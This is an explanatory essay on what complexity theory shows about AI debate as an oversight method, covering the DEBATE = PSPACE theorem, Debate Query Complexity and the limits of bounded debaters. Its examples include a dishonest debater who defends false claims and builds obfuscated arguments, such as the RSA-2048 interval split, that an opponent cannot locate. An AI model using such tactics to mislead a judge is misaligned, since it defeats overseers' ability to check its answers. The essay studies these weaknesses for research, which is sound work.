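# What asymptotic worst-case complexity results can show about AI debate as a method of oversight

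## What does the theorem "debate reaches PSPACE" say?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question before a weaker judge, who decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

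"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person asking where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until they have made a fixed number of short statements, and then the judge picks a winner. The judge never has to compare all the destinations in the world. If each debater has attacked the weakest part of the other's case, the judge only has to rule on the small point still in dispute.

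It is hard to say whether debate lets a weak human judge settle questions far beyond their own ability. Irving, Christiano and Amodei therefore also ask the question about algorithms, where computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, can give exact answers. Their Theorem 1 shows that debate before a judge with limited running time can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE under optimal play, in which each debater always makes the best available move, however much computation it takes to find. Most theorists believe this class is far larger than what the judge could settle alone.

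### Problems, growth and classes

A decision problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, one for each possible input. For example, the problem of deciding whether a given number N is prime includes the question "Is 91 prime?" (no, since 91 = 7 × 13). Theorists measure an input by its length n, which here is the number of digits in N, not N itself. A 100-digit number is a short input, even though counting up to it would take far longer than the age of the universe.

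They then ask how an algorithm's running time grows with n. The notation O(n²) means that, once n is large enough, the time is at most some unspecified constant times n². A polynomial such as n³ and an exponential such as 2ⁿ are close at n = 10, at 1,000 and 1,024, but at n = 100 they are a million and about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Such results are asymptotic because they describe growth as n increases without limit. They are usually also worst-case, meaning that the bound must hold for every input of length n. Trial division (try 2, then 3, then 4) finds a factor of an even number at once but takes hopelessly long on the product of two 50-digit primes, so its worst-case running time is set by inputs like the second.

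P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena proved in 2002 that testing whether a number is prime is in P.

NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But checking a proposed list of 300 names takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair.

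PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In the board game Hex, for example, two players fill an n × n board with stones, and each tries to connect a pair of opposite sides. Deciding whether the player to move has a forced win from a given position is in PSPACE, because a program can work through every line of play in turn, reusing the same memory each time. The running time grows very quickly with n, but the memory only has to hold one line of at most n² moves, plus some bookkeeping. A program can also reuse memory to try every possible proof for an NP problem, so PSPACE contains NP, which in turn contains P.

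These classes hardly depend on the kind of computer. For memory, Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, points out that essentially every model of computation that counts all the bits of storage gives the same classes. For time, the extended Church–Turing thesis claims that a standard computer can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slow-down. A data centre is much faster than a laptop, for example, but the same problems are in P for both. Quantum computers are the most likely exception, because they can factor large numbers in polynomial time and no published method for ordinary computers does. Some versions of the thesis therefore let the standard computer be a quantum one. The thesis is a conjecture about physics. If it holds, it also limits what any AI debater can do, whatever its design.

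Oracles come up throughout the theory of debate. An oracle is a black box that answers questions in one step. A program can consult it as often as its running time allows but cannot inspect how it works. Theorists therefore use oracles to model human judgement, for example as a box that takes in a sentence and returns whether a certain person would accept it. A result relativises if it still holds when every party has access to the same oracle. Relativising arguments cannot settle every question. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch recalls that P = NP holds with some oracles and P ≠ NP with others, so no relativising argument can settle which of the two is true.

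### The theorem and its proof

Debate lets the judge decide more problems because it allows more moves. Without debaters, a polynomial-time judge decides exactly the problems in P. If one debater makes one statement, the judge can check it as a proof and so decide the problems in NP. Irving, Christiano and Amodei use NP as the baseline for a judge without debate.

Now suppose two debaters disagree about whether the largest group of mutual friends on Facebook has exactly 300 people. Alice defends "yes" and names a group of 300. Bob defends "no" and may reply with a group of 301. The judge checks a group only by looking up whether each pair of people in it are friends. Alice's claim is true if there exists a group of 300 that passes this check and, for all groups of 301 that Bob might name, Bob's group fails it. "There exists" corresponds to Alice's move, and "for all" corresponds to Bob's.

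Theorem 1 extends this pattern to a polynomial number of moves. Spelled out, it runs as follows. For every decision problem L in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge J such that, on every input x, optimal play before J leads to the correct answer to the question whether x is a yes-instance of L. In symbols, x is a yes-instance exactly when

∃m₁ ∀m₂ ∃m₃ ∀m₄ … J(x, m₁, m₂, m₃, m₄, …) = 1,

where Alice chooses the odd-numbered moves, Bob chooses the even-numbered ones, and both the number of moves and their length stay below a polynomial in n.

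The proof has to turn an arbitrary computation with limited memory into such a chain. Take a program that decides L. A snapshot of the program records everything in its memory and its current place in the code. Let s be the number of bits needed to write one down, which is polynomial in n because L is in PSPACE. There are at most 2ˢ different snapshots, and a program that returned to an earlier snapshot would loop forever, so this one must finish within 2ˢ steps. Assume also that it clears its memory before it answers, so that there is only one "yes" snapshot, and that it stays in its final snapshot after answering. Then x is in L exactly when the starting snapshot for x leads to the "yes" snapshot in 2ˢ steps.

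Snapshot a leads to snapshot b in t steps exactly when there exists a midpoint snapshot m such that a leads to m in t/2 steps and m leads to b in t/2 steps. The "and" is equivalent to a "for all" over the two halves, so each halving adds one "there exists" and one "for all". After s halvings, a claim about 2ˢ steps is reduced to claims about single steps.

In the debate, Alice claims that the program answers "yes" and names the snapshot halfway through its run. Bob picks the half that he disputes. Alice names the snapshot halfway through that half, Bob picks again, and they continue for s rounds. They are left with a claim that one step of the program leads from one named snapshot to another. The judge runs that step from the first snapshot and checks whether the result matches the second.

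If the true answer is "yes", Alice can name the snapshots that the program really passes through, so all her claims are true and Bob has no false one to pick. If the true answer is "no", Alice's opening claim is false. Whatever midpoint she names, at least one half must also be false, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob picks a false half every time, until the false claim covers a single step and the judge can see that it is false. In both cases the honest debater, the one who defends the correct answer, has a winning strategy, which completes the proof.

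For example, a debate about a program whose snapshots take up 100 bits (about a dozen characters of text) lasts 100 rounds. The program itself can run for up to 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

The converse also holds. A program with polynomial memory can explore all the possible debates before a given judge one line at a time, just as it explores a game of Hex, so debates of this form can decide only problems in PSPACE. This gives the 2018 paper's equation, DEBATE = PSPACE. The argument also relativises, meaning that it still works when the program may consult an oracle. If the disputed step is a question to the oracle, the judge checks it by putting the same question. Proof systems with a single prover also reach PSPACE, but that result does not relativise. The equality fails relative to some oracle, a known result restated in *The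 SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (2026).

### Counting the primes below 16

Irving, Christiano and Amodei illustrate the idea with prime counting, which needs no machine snapshots. The halving works on a range of numbers instead.

There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to seven because the judge can check the addition. The true figures are 4 and 2, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob challenges a wrong one, and Alice then has to split that half in the same way.

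| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Her split | True split | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

Alice has now claimed that 15 is prime. The judge tries 3, finds that it divides 15, and awards the debate to Bob. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, for instance by splitting seven into 5 + 2, but then Bob would have challenged the lower half and she would have ended up claiming that some other non-prime number is prime. If she had truthfully said six, Bob could have challenged 8–15, then 8–11, then 10–11, and finally 11, and the judge would have found that 11 is prime.

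Four rounds were enough because 16 is 2⁴. For the primes below 2⁶⁴, a range of about 18 billion billion numbers, the debate takes 64 rounds, and the judge performs 64 additions and one primality test. The debaters do all the counting. A truthful Alice needs the exact count for every range that Bob might choose. If she gives a false count, Bob needs to know which of her figures is wrong.

Theorists call the task of counting the inputs that pass some easy test a #P problem (pronounced "sharp P"). Nobody knows whether all such counts can be done in polynomial time, as Fortnow notes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The halving debate works for all of them, because the judge only needs to add and to run the easy test once.

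The protocol has difficulties that don't appear in the small example. Irving, Christiano and Amodei observe that even a plain average over a large data set requires a debate whose length is logarithmic in the size of the set, because the disputed portion has to be halved repeatedly until a single entry remains. The debaters also need to describe each subset in a way that a human judge can follow, which is trivial for ranges of whole numbers but might not be for subsets of patient records.

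### What the theorem assumes

The proof uses five assumptions, all of them strong.

- Each problem gets its own judge algorithm. The prime-counting judge can test for primality, and the judge of the snapshot debate has the program's code.
- The judge's verdicts are exact. The whole dispute comes down to one check, so a judge who believed that 15 is prime would have confirmed that there are seven primes below 16.
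- The debaters have unlimited computing power. To name the first midpoint of a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, Alice must in general run half of it.
- Play is optimal. An honest debater who once challenges the wrong half has lost.
- The debate may run to polynomially many moves of polynomial length. With a fixed number of moves the reach is smaller, as far as anyone knows.

The snapshot proof also relies on a program without randomness. Irving, Christiano and Amodei warn that if every step of a simulation includes some noise, Alice can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible while the outcome is extremely improbable. Writing the random choices into the question beforehand makes the theorem hold again, but Irving and his colleagues thought it likely that no realistic debater could learn the resulting game.

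The assumption about the judge is the easiest one to misread. Theorem 1 shows that for every problem in PSPACE there is a judge who makes the correct answer win under optimal play, which is a much weaker claim than that one judge does this for every such problem. Anyone who wants to use debate already has a judge, perhaps a particular doctor, and a stream of questions about treatments. With that doctor as the judge, optimal play still picks out an answer to each yes-or-no question, namely the one a debater can defend before this doctor against any opponent. But the theorem gives no reason to think that this answer is true, because its proof makes the true answer win by constructing a suitable judge for each problem.

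There is a partial way round this, because PSPACE has complete problems, into which every other problem in the class can be translated in polynomial time. One of them is deciding whether a logical formula with alternating quantifiers is true. A single judge who can evaluate a formula once all its variables have values would therefore be enough for all of PSPACE. But the problem-specific choice then moves from the judge to the translation, which somebody has to write for each problem and trust. Writing one is routine for prime counting, but nobody has a translation for "is this treatment safe for this patient?", and it is far from clear what one would look like.

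### What the authors claimed

Irving, Christiano and Amodei described their complexity-theoretic arguments as "analogies only" and did not offer the theorem as proof that debate works with human judges. Real debaters cannot play the PSPACE game perfectly, and under the extended Church–Turing thesis no future hardware will change that unless PSPACE is much closer to polynomial time than theorists expect.

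"AI safety via debate" uses the theorem to argue about what limits a trained system. When a person grades answers directly, training can reward only the correct answers that the person can recognise. In the idealised debate, the verdicts of an equally weak judge reward correct answers to much harder problems. The system's own capacity, rather than the supervision signal, may then be the limit. An existence proof under ideal conditions is a reasonable way to support this claim, because the claim is about what the limit could be.

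"AI safety via debate" treats the success of debate with practical systems and human judges as an empirical question, and reports a small initial experiment on handwritten digits. It suggests that above some threshold of judge quality, only capacity would limit debate in practice. But it also warns that the theoretical result might not hold when debaters rely on powerful informal reasoning, or when people cannot state their standards of judgement formally.

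### Is PSPACE really larger than P?

Theorem 1 holds whether or not P equals PSPACE, but it matters less if they are equal. In that case, every PSPACE problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm that needs no debaters, and the theorem would not show that debate lets a polynomial-time judge decide more problems.

Nobody has ruled this out. Williams calls P ≠ PSPACE widely believed but reports little progress over the decades on separating time from memory. A proof would have to show that some problem solvable with memory proportional to the input length n can't be solved in time O(nᵏ) for any k. Williams proved that any computation taking t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can be done with about √(t log t) memory. It follows that some problems solvable in linear memory require nearly n² time, which is just short of k = 2. Lowering the memory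 bound from roughly √t to an arbitrarily small power of t would prove P ≠ PSPACE.

That was in February 2025. AI systems have since settled many old problems in this field, but whether P equals PSPACE is still open in December 2026. A proof that P = PSPACE would also have shown that P = NP, and Fortnow's 3 December post on the blog Computational Complexity still treats P versus NP as unsolved. The evidence that nobody has proved P ≠ PSPACE is less direct but still strong. In late November, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but Fortnow explains in his post on that result that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (Daniel, 2026), a preprint from the same month, still treats Williams's bound as the benchmark for deterministic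 machines. Its separations, for randomised and quantum machines, concern running times only slightly above n. The nearest entry in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the company's October results in theoretical computer science, is a better memory bound for single-tape machines, a more restricted model.

Belief that P ≠ PSPACE is still strong. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the probability of P ≠ NP at 96 per cent, and P ≠ PSPACE is at least as probable, since it follows from P ≠ NP. His estimate had fallen from 97 to 95 per cent in the autumn, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. That hypothesis states that 3-SAT, the standard NP problem of satisfying a logical formula built from three-part clauses, takes time at least 2 to the power cn for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of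 variables. Researchers had based many other hardness results on it. Fortnow stresses in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm is only slightly faster than that and far from polynomial. Still, the refutation shows that a hardness assumption can be widely used for a quarter of a century and be false.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei compare debate with direct judging of NP questions. Debate beats that baseline only if NP ≠ PSPACE, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ PSPACE and so is also unproved.

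Even a proof settling whether P equals PSPACE would not show how much more a judge can decide in practice with debate than alone. Fortnow remarks that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P ≠ NP is compatible with programs that work well on the problems people care about. Both points also hold for P and PSPACE.

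## What does a result about ever-larger inputs say about one real question?

P, NP and PSPACE are classes of infinite families of questions, but someone who wants to use debate usually has one question, or perhaps a few thousand. Changing the answer to every question shorter than a billion characters would not change which of these classes a family belongs to.

### Stored answers

For any single yes-or-no question, some constant-time algorithm gives the correct answer. If one program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no", one of them is correct, even if nobody knows which. For a finite set of questions, a program can look up each answer in a stored table. Every finite set of questions is therefore in P, however hard the questions seem, and the distinction between P and PSPACE does not apply to such a set.

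Lichtenstein and Sipser proved in 1980 that deciding who can win from a given position in the board game Go on an n × n board is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. This doesn't prove that Go is hard in any practical sense on the 19 × 19 board people use. The theorem does not rule out a fast method that works on every board up to that size and fails on larger ones. A 19 × 19 board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹ arrangements of stones, or about 10¹⁷². Leaving aside the rule against repeating positions, a table with two entries per arrangement, one for each player to move, would list the winner from every position. By the standards of complexity theory, 19 × 19 Go therefore takes constant time, because O-notation ignores the size of constants. The table itself would not fit in the observable universe, which has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

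In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson argues against the claim that no computer could ever pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to it. He supposes that two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one accepts the other as conscious. A table with a reply for every possible conversation up to that length would be absurdly large but finite, so a machine that passes is possible in principle. Aaronson concludes that anyone who still wants to argue for impossibility has to talk about how the required resources grow with the length of the conversation. He admits a tension, since he has just limited that length, and finds it unclear whether the test even makes sense for arbitrarily long conversations, because human conversational capacity is finite.

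The same doubt applies to many questions people might want to settle by debate. "Is this treatment safe for this patient?" could belong to a family in which the patient's records get longer, or to one in which the number of interacting drugs grows. Those families may well be in different complexity classes, and the question itself doesn't determine which family to use. Prime counting is a good example partly because its family is obvious.

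Complexity theorists know about stored tables and use the classes anyway. This is partly for convenience, since a polynomial-time program that calls another polynomial-time program still runs in polynomial time. It is also because, in their experience, polynomial time has usually meant "usable" and exponential time "unusable". Aaronson grants that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps (it takes fewer steps until n reaches about 31 trillion), but algorithms like these rarely turn up. He lists why the rule usually holds among the questions that philosophers could help with. The experience behind the rule comes from algorithms that people have written and run, so it gives only weak support for extending the rule to debates, which have no comparable track record.

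Even where the rule holds, constant factors can decide which method is better for a given input. *Complexity no bar to AI*, an essay on whether hardness results limit AI, calls them one of the major traps in practical uses of complexity classes, because a simple algorithm from a worse class can beat a sophisticated one from a better class. For example, the multiplication method children learn at school takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, while more advanced methods take about n log n log log n. If each step of the advanced method took a hundred times as long, it would be faster only for numbers with more than about 4,300 digits.

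*Classifying Problems into Complexity Classes*, a survey by Gasarch, distinguishes two ways to say how hard a problem is. For a concrete problem, the answer can be an amount of work, such as two hours on a supercomputer or two years for ten programmers. For a type of problem, such as sorting lists, it is a growth rate, in this case roughly n log n steps. Theorem 1 gives a growth rate, but an overseer needs to know how much work a concrete problem will take.

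### Polynomial time and what people can do

The theorem also uses polynomial time to represent what the human judge can do. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger extended this idea to other methods of supervising AI in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. He assumed a human who can solve every problem in P and nothing beyond it, and asked which problems each method would solve if training worked perfectly. He found that debate would solve problems in PSPACE, while some other methods would solve problems in R, the class of all decision problems that a computer can solve given unlimited time and memory.

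Several commenters objected. One started from the premise that physical machines can't solve problems outside P, and another combined it with Hubinger's assumption that humans can solve everything in P. Together, the premises imply that no machine can solve a problem that humans can't. That is plainly false, so one of the premises must be wrong. The second commenter thought it was Hubinger's, because "Complexity classes impose scaling limits; humans have resource limits; these are very different." A person can solve any satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, although satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that every problem in NP translates into it. But a person can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P.

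Another commenter pointed out that sorting is in P, yet nobody can sort 3↑↑↑3 values. (The arrows denote a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, more than seven trillion levels high.) Much smaller inputs can also be impractical for a person. Sorting a million cards takes about 20 million comparisons, or some 230 days at one comparison per second without sleep. A judge allowed n³ steps for a question of n characters could take a billion steps on a question of 1,000 characters, which at the same pace is 32 years.

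Aaronson has a different reason for doubting that people can efficiently solve every problem in P. Some problems, such as testing whether a number is prime, are known to be in P only because of sophisticated mathematics. A person could work through the algorithm with pencil and paper, but if those are allowed, Aaronson asks, why not a computer? He mentions an experiment in which Andrew Drucker multiplied ten-digit numbers in his head, using a collection of stock photographs as a memory aid. What a person can do "unaided" depends on what counts as an aid, and the same holds for a debate judge who has a calculator, a search engine or an AI assistant.

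People can also solve some large instances of hard problems. For example, they can easily see that 1,001 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes. Written as a logical formula, this is a satisfiability problem, and Aaronson describes how the standard programs of the time would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps without finding the reason they all fail. So human ability isn't simply a smaller version of P, because it excludes most large instances of easy problems and includes some large instances of hard ones.

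Theorem 1 extends what the judge can decide from P to PSPACE, but many questions that a real judge can't answer are probably in P. The commenter who brought up sorting gave the example of estimating the aerodynamic efficiency of a wind turbine. If no human had written a good program for this and a general AI system then designed and ran one, the problem would have been in P all along. An overseer would still want help checking the AI's figure, and a theorem about PSPACE has no particular bearing on whether debate would provide that help.

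Others in the thread defended the classes as a rough guide. One wrote that P captures the problems physical machines can solve in a way that scales reasonably. Rohin Shah, who created the Alignment Newsletter, accepted in his summary of the post that the theorems don't apply directly, because real people can't solve arbitrary polynomial-time problems. He still thought the exercise worthwhile, and compared it to proving that a learning algorithm reaches the best solution under idealised conditions before adapting it for practical use. This is a reasonable way to choose between designs, but it gives no estimate of how well any of them works on a question of a given size.

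### What a polynomial slow-down can cost

The extended Church–Turing thesis seems to offer a way around the limits of human judges. Suppose an AI system reaches a conclusion by a process that no person can follow. Brown-Cohen and Irving, in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, note that the AI's process and human judgement are both computations. If the thesis is right, the AI's reasoning has a version made of steps that people can judge, which reaches the same conclusion and is at most polynomially longer than the original.

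Brown-Cohen and Irving add that a weaker objection still applies. A version that is "at most polynomially longer" can still be far too long. Suppose the AI takes 10⁶ steps. If the slow-down is quadratic, the human-readable version takes 10¹² steps, and if quartic, 10²⁴. At a billion steps per second, the original takes a thousandth of a second, the quadratic version 17 minutes and the quartic version about 32 million years. Even that speed is optimistic, because a single step in this setting may be a prediction of what a person would say about a paragraph of text, which takes a language model far longer than a billionth of a second.

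The slow-down might be large because a language model may learn quick rules of thumb from its training data that work well but that nobody can justify in a few lines. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that verifying an answer by human judgement might then take about as many steps as there are items in the training set, while the model itself reaches the answer with a short calculation. Similarly, an experienced chess player can see at a glance that a position is lost but would need hours to demonstrate it.

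To make the number of steps explicit, they replace the word "polynomial" with a cost function. One oracle represents human judgement, and a second, more knowledgeable one represents what the AI can tell in a single step. The cost function gives the number of human-readable steps needed to reproduce one answer from the AI's oracle. If each of the AI's 10⁶ steps expands into 10⁶ human-readable steps, the total is 10¹², and if each expands into 10¹⁸, the total is 10²⁴. The hope is that the debaters only have to expand the steps they disagree about, but such recursive debates have their own problems when the debaters have limited computing power.

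The slow-down argument is consistent with Theorem 1, whose debaters have unlimited computing power and can run a computation of 10²⁴ steps as easily as one of 10⁶. Real debaters have limited computing power, so the outcome for them depends on an exponent that neither the theorem nor the thesis gives. Brown-Cohen and Irving treat this exponent as an unknown.

### Bounds for a fixed size

The best reply to the fixed-size objection is to prove bounds for particular sizes, which theorists can sometimes do. Aaronson cites Stockmeyer and Meyer, who showed that deciding the truth of formulas of up to 610 symbols in a certain logical language takes a circuit of at least 10¹²⁵ gates. A circuit is a fixed network of simple logical operations, or gates, for inputs of one length. A stored table is also a circuit, so the bound applies to stored tables too. But their problem is much harder than anything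 in PSPACE, so the bound doesn't directly apply to debate.

Brown-Cohen and Irving hope that debate protocols can do for AI training what cryptographic protocols do for computer security, by offering provable guarantees under clear assumptions that also match what happens in practice. Cryptographers supplement the theorem that breaking a code takes more than polynomial time with an estimate of how many operations the best known attack needs for a key of a given length, and they choose the length accordingly.

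In the proof of Theorem 1, a snapshot of a program with one megabyte of memory takes up about 8 million bits. If nothing more is known about the running time, the debate may need 8 million rounds, and Alice's snapshots come to 8 terabytes. If everyone knows that the program finishes within 10¹² steps, 40 rounds of halving are enough, and her snapshots come to 40 megabytes. For the same program, the worst-case bound can therefore be 200,000 times larger than what a particular case requires.

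### Debate Query Complexity

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to reach the correct verdict. The bits may come from the input or the debate transcript, and the judge can use the bits already inspected to decide where to look next. As before, the honest debater must have a strategy that wins against every opponent. The transcript can be any length, because only the bits the judge inspects count.

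Suppose the question is whether every entry in a table of 2²⁰ (about a million) yes-or-no entries is "yes". The debater who denies this names the position of a "no". The judge reads the position, which takes 20 bits, and then checks that entry, for a total of 21 bits. The judge must read at least 20 bits, because any entry could change the answer, and a judge who reads ℓ bits, using what it has read to decide where to look next, can reach at most about 2^ℓ different places. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same argument to prove that the judge must read at least log₂ n bits for any function that depends on all n bits of its input. Even if the judge may pick places at random and be wrong a third of the time, the minimum is still log₂ n − 3.

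Debates about more complicated questions use cross-examination. Suppose a circuit with s gates computes the answer from the input, Alice defends "no" (output 0), and Bob defends "yes" (output 1). Alice writes down a value for every gate. Bob then names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or names the final gate if Alice gave it the value 1. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three of Alice's values, one for the gate and two for its inputs. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if it is the final gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

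When the true answer is "no", an honest Alice gives the correct values and Bob has nothing to point to. When it is "yes", Alice must either report 1 for the final gate or give a false value for some gate, and Bob can point to that gate. The Debate Query Complexity is therefore at most log₂ s + 3. This bound has no hidden constants and holds for circuits of every size.

| Gates in the circuit | Bits the judge reads | Values Alice writes down |
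|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 23 | 125 kilobytes |
| 10¹² | 43 | 125 gigabytes |
| 10²⁴ | 83 | 125 billion terabytes |

Going from 10¹² to 10²⁴ gates adds only 40 bits to what the judge has to read, but it makes Alice's task a trillion times larger, and Bob has to find the faulty gate among all 10²⁴. Cross-examination therefore resolves the fixed-size objection for the judge, but the debaters still face the polynomial slow-down.

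The main theorem extends the method to every problem that debate can settle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the functions with Debate Query Complexity O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is like PSPACE, except that the program also receives a hint of polynomial length, which is the same for all inputs of a given length. The hint can store some answers, but it is too short to store them for all 2ⁿ inputs of length n.

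The proof that every problem in the class needs only O(log n) bits starts from an ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge, whose computation can be written as a circuit of polynomial size. After the debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate in that circuit, and Bob picks one gate for the final judge to check. The final judge checks only that one step of the original judge's computation. For the converse, a judge who reads only a·log₂ n bits, for some constant a, can look at only about nᵃ different positions across all the ways the debate could go. The debaters can leave out any round the judge could never look at, and a table of polynomial length, which serves as the hint, can describe everything the judge might do.

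Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem being decided". That figure is too low as a general estimate. Twenty is log₂ of a million, which is the minimum for any function that depends on its whole input. The number their proof guarantees is log₂ of the size of the original judge's circuit, plus 3. If the circuit has n³ gates, this comes to 63 bits, and a larger exponent would raise it. The correction makes little practical difference here, since 63 bits is still very little to read, but it shows that O-notation can hide a factor of three in a paper about how many queries are needed.

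Much less is known about the minimum computation a judge would need without debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that when their paper appeared, the best known lower bound for an explicitly described problem in NP was about 5n gates. For inputs of 1,000 bits, nobody could rule out a circuit of roughly 5,000 gates that solves the problem with no debate at all. They also explain why measuring how many bits a judge must read won't easily improve this bound. Proving that some NP problem needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits of reading in every debate would also prove that its circuits need at least 8n gates, which would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Theorists can therefore say how few bits a judge needs to read in a debate at a fixed input size, but the claim that the same judge couldn't solve the problem without debate rests on asymptotic conjectures.

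### What the count of bits leaves out

A person can read 43 bits in a few seconds, but using them may take much longer. About 40 of them give the address of a gate. To check that gate, the judge has to know what kind of gate it is and which two gates feed into it. The proof assumes that everyone knows the circuit's layout, but no human judge will have read a diagram with 10¹² gates. The judge would have to rely on software to look up the address, and somebody would have to be confident that the circuit answers the question being debated.

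A single bit of human judgement can take a lot of work to produce. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of an AI system that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions tell it to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and deciding whether a study has such a flaw requires human judgement. In their simplest protocol, one AI system writes out the whole review with its predictions of what an expert would say at each point, the other picks a step to dispute, and the judge consults human judgement at most once. That consultation produces one bit, but an expert may have to spend a day reading a paper and its supplementary data to provide it. A debate that ended in a disagreement about simple arithmetic would get the same Debate Query Complexity score as this one.

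Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and leave open whether the judge's reading would stay logarithmic if the debaters had realistic limits. They also ask what happens if the judge is a large language model, whose workings the debaters can't inspect, and how questions about human values would change the amount of reading. Another open question is whether debates between actual language models show logarithmic scaling at all. Until somebody tests this, the claim that human effort grows with log n describes how many places the judge must look at. To estimate the total time, an overseer would have to multiply that number by the time per place, which the theory doesn't give.

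### How long constants delayed proof systems

Computer scientists have faced this kind of problem before, in outsourced computation. A client with a weak computer sends a program to a powerful one and wants evidence that the result is correct without running the program again. By the early 1990s, theorists had shown that the powerful machine can write a proof that the client checks by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. The theorems were correct, but for many years nobody could use them because writing the proofs took far too long. In 2012, Setty, McPherson, Blumberg and Walfish built a working system from these ideas. They reported improving performance by a factor of 10²⁰, about the ratio of three trillion years to one second, and still described the result as only arguably practical, in some cases.

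The technology is now in commercial use, mainly on blockchains. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025), a paper on attacks that exploit mispriced blockchain transactions, describes the most popular approach, called a ZKVM. The system records a program's run in a table, with a row for each clock cycle of a processor and a column for each register (a small unit of storage). The prover then shows that each row follows from the one before according to the processor's rules. The rows closely resemble the snapshots in the proof of Theorem 1, but there is no opponent to point out a wrong row, so the prover has to use cryptography to prove that every row is correct.

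The work needed to produce the proof increases with the number of cycles, but O-notation doesn't show how much work that is in practice. *Unaligned Incentives" explains that real systems also add tables for memory and for frequent operations such as hash functions, which must be analyzed carefully to calculate the work exactly. Proving that a program ran correctly still usually takes several orders of magnitude longer than running it, so researchers measure the two separately. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) gives execution and proving times for 58 benchmark programs, from numerical calculations to cryptographic routines, on two such systems, RISC Zero and SP1, to find out how much the standard techniques for speeding up ordinary programs affect these times.

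This history is a reason not to dismiss Theorem 1 merely because its constants are unknown. Large constants delayed the practical use of a sound theory by about two decades, and then engineers removed most of them. Debate has an advantage over these systems when the question is a formal computation. In cross-examination, Alice has to write down only one bit per gate, because Bob does the work that a single prover needs cryptography to do.

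The engineers who improved proof systems could measure the overhead they were trying to reduce by comparing the time taken to run a program with the time taken to produce the proof. For debate about ordinary questions, the corresponding overhead is the number of human-readable steps needed to replace one step of an AI system's reasoning. Measuring it would require already having a human-readable version of that reasoning.

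## What is left when the debaters' computing power is limited?

In the proof of Theorem 1, if Alice's opening claim is false, she can split it in two with almost no computation by inventing a midpoint. Bob then has to know which half is false, which may mean running much of the original computation himself. A debater with unlimited computing power can always do that, but if both debaters are AI systems with similar, limited resources, refuting a false claim can take far more computation than making it.

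### A false claim that neither debater can locate

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge to find its two prime factors. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. Both debaters know that this is false, because a standard test shows it almost at once. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no published method for ordinary computers finds the factors of such a number in a feasible time.

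Alice can argue that if the number had factors, one of them would be below its square root, which is about 10³⁰⁸. She divides the numbers up to that point into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true, and Bob has to challenge the false one without knowing which it is. Alice then divides the interval he picks into ten again, and they continue until one number is left and the judge tries dividing by it.

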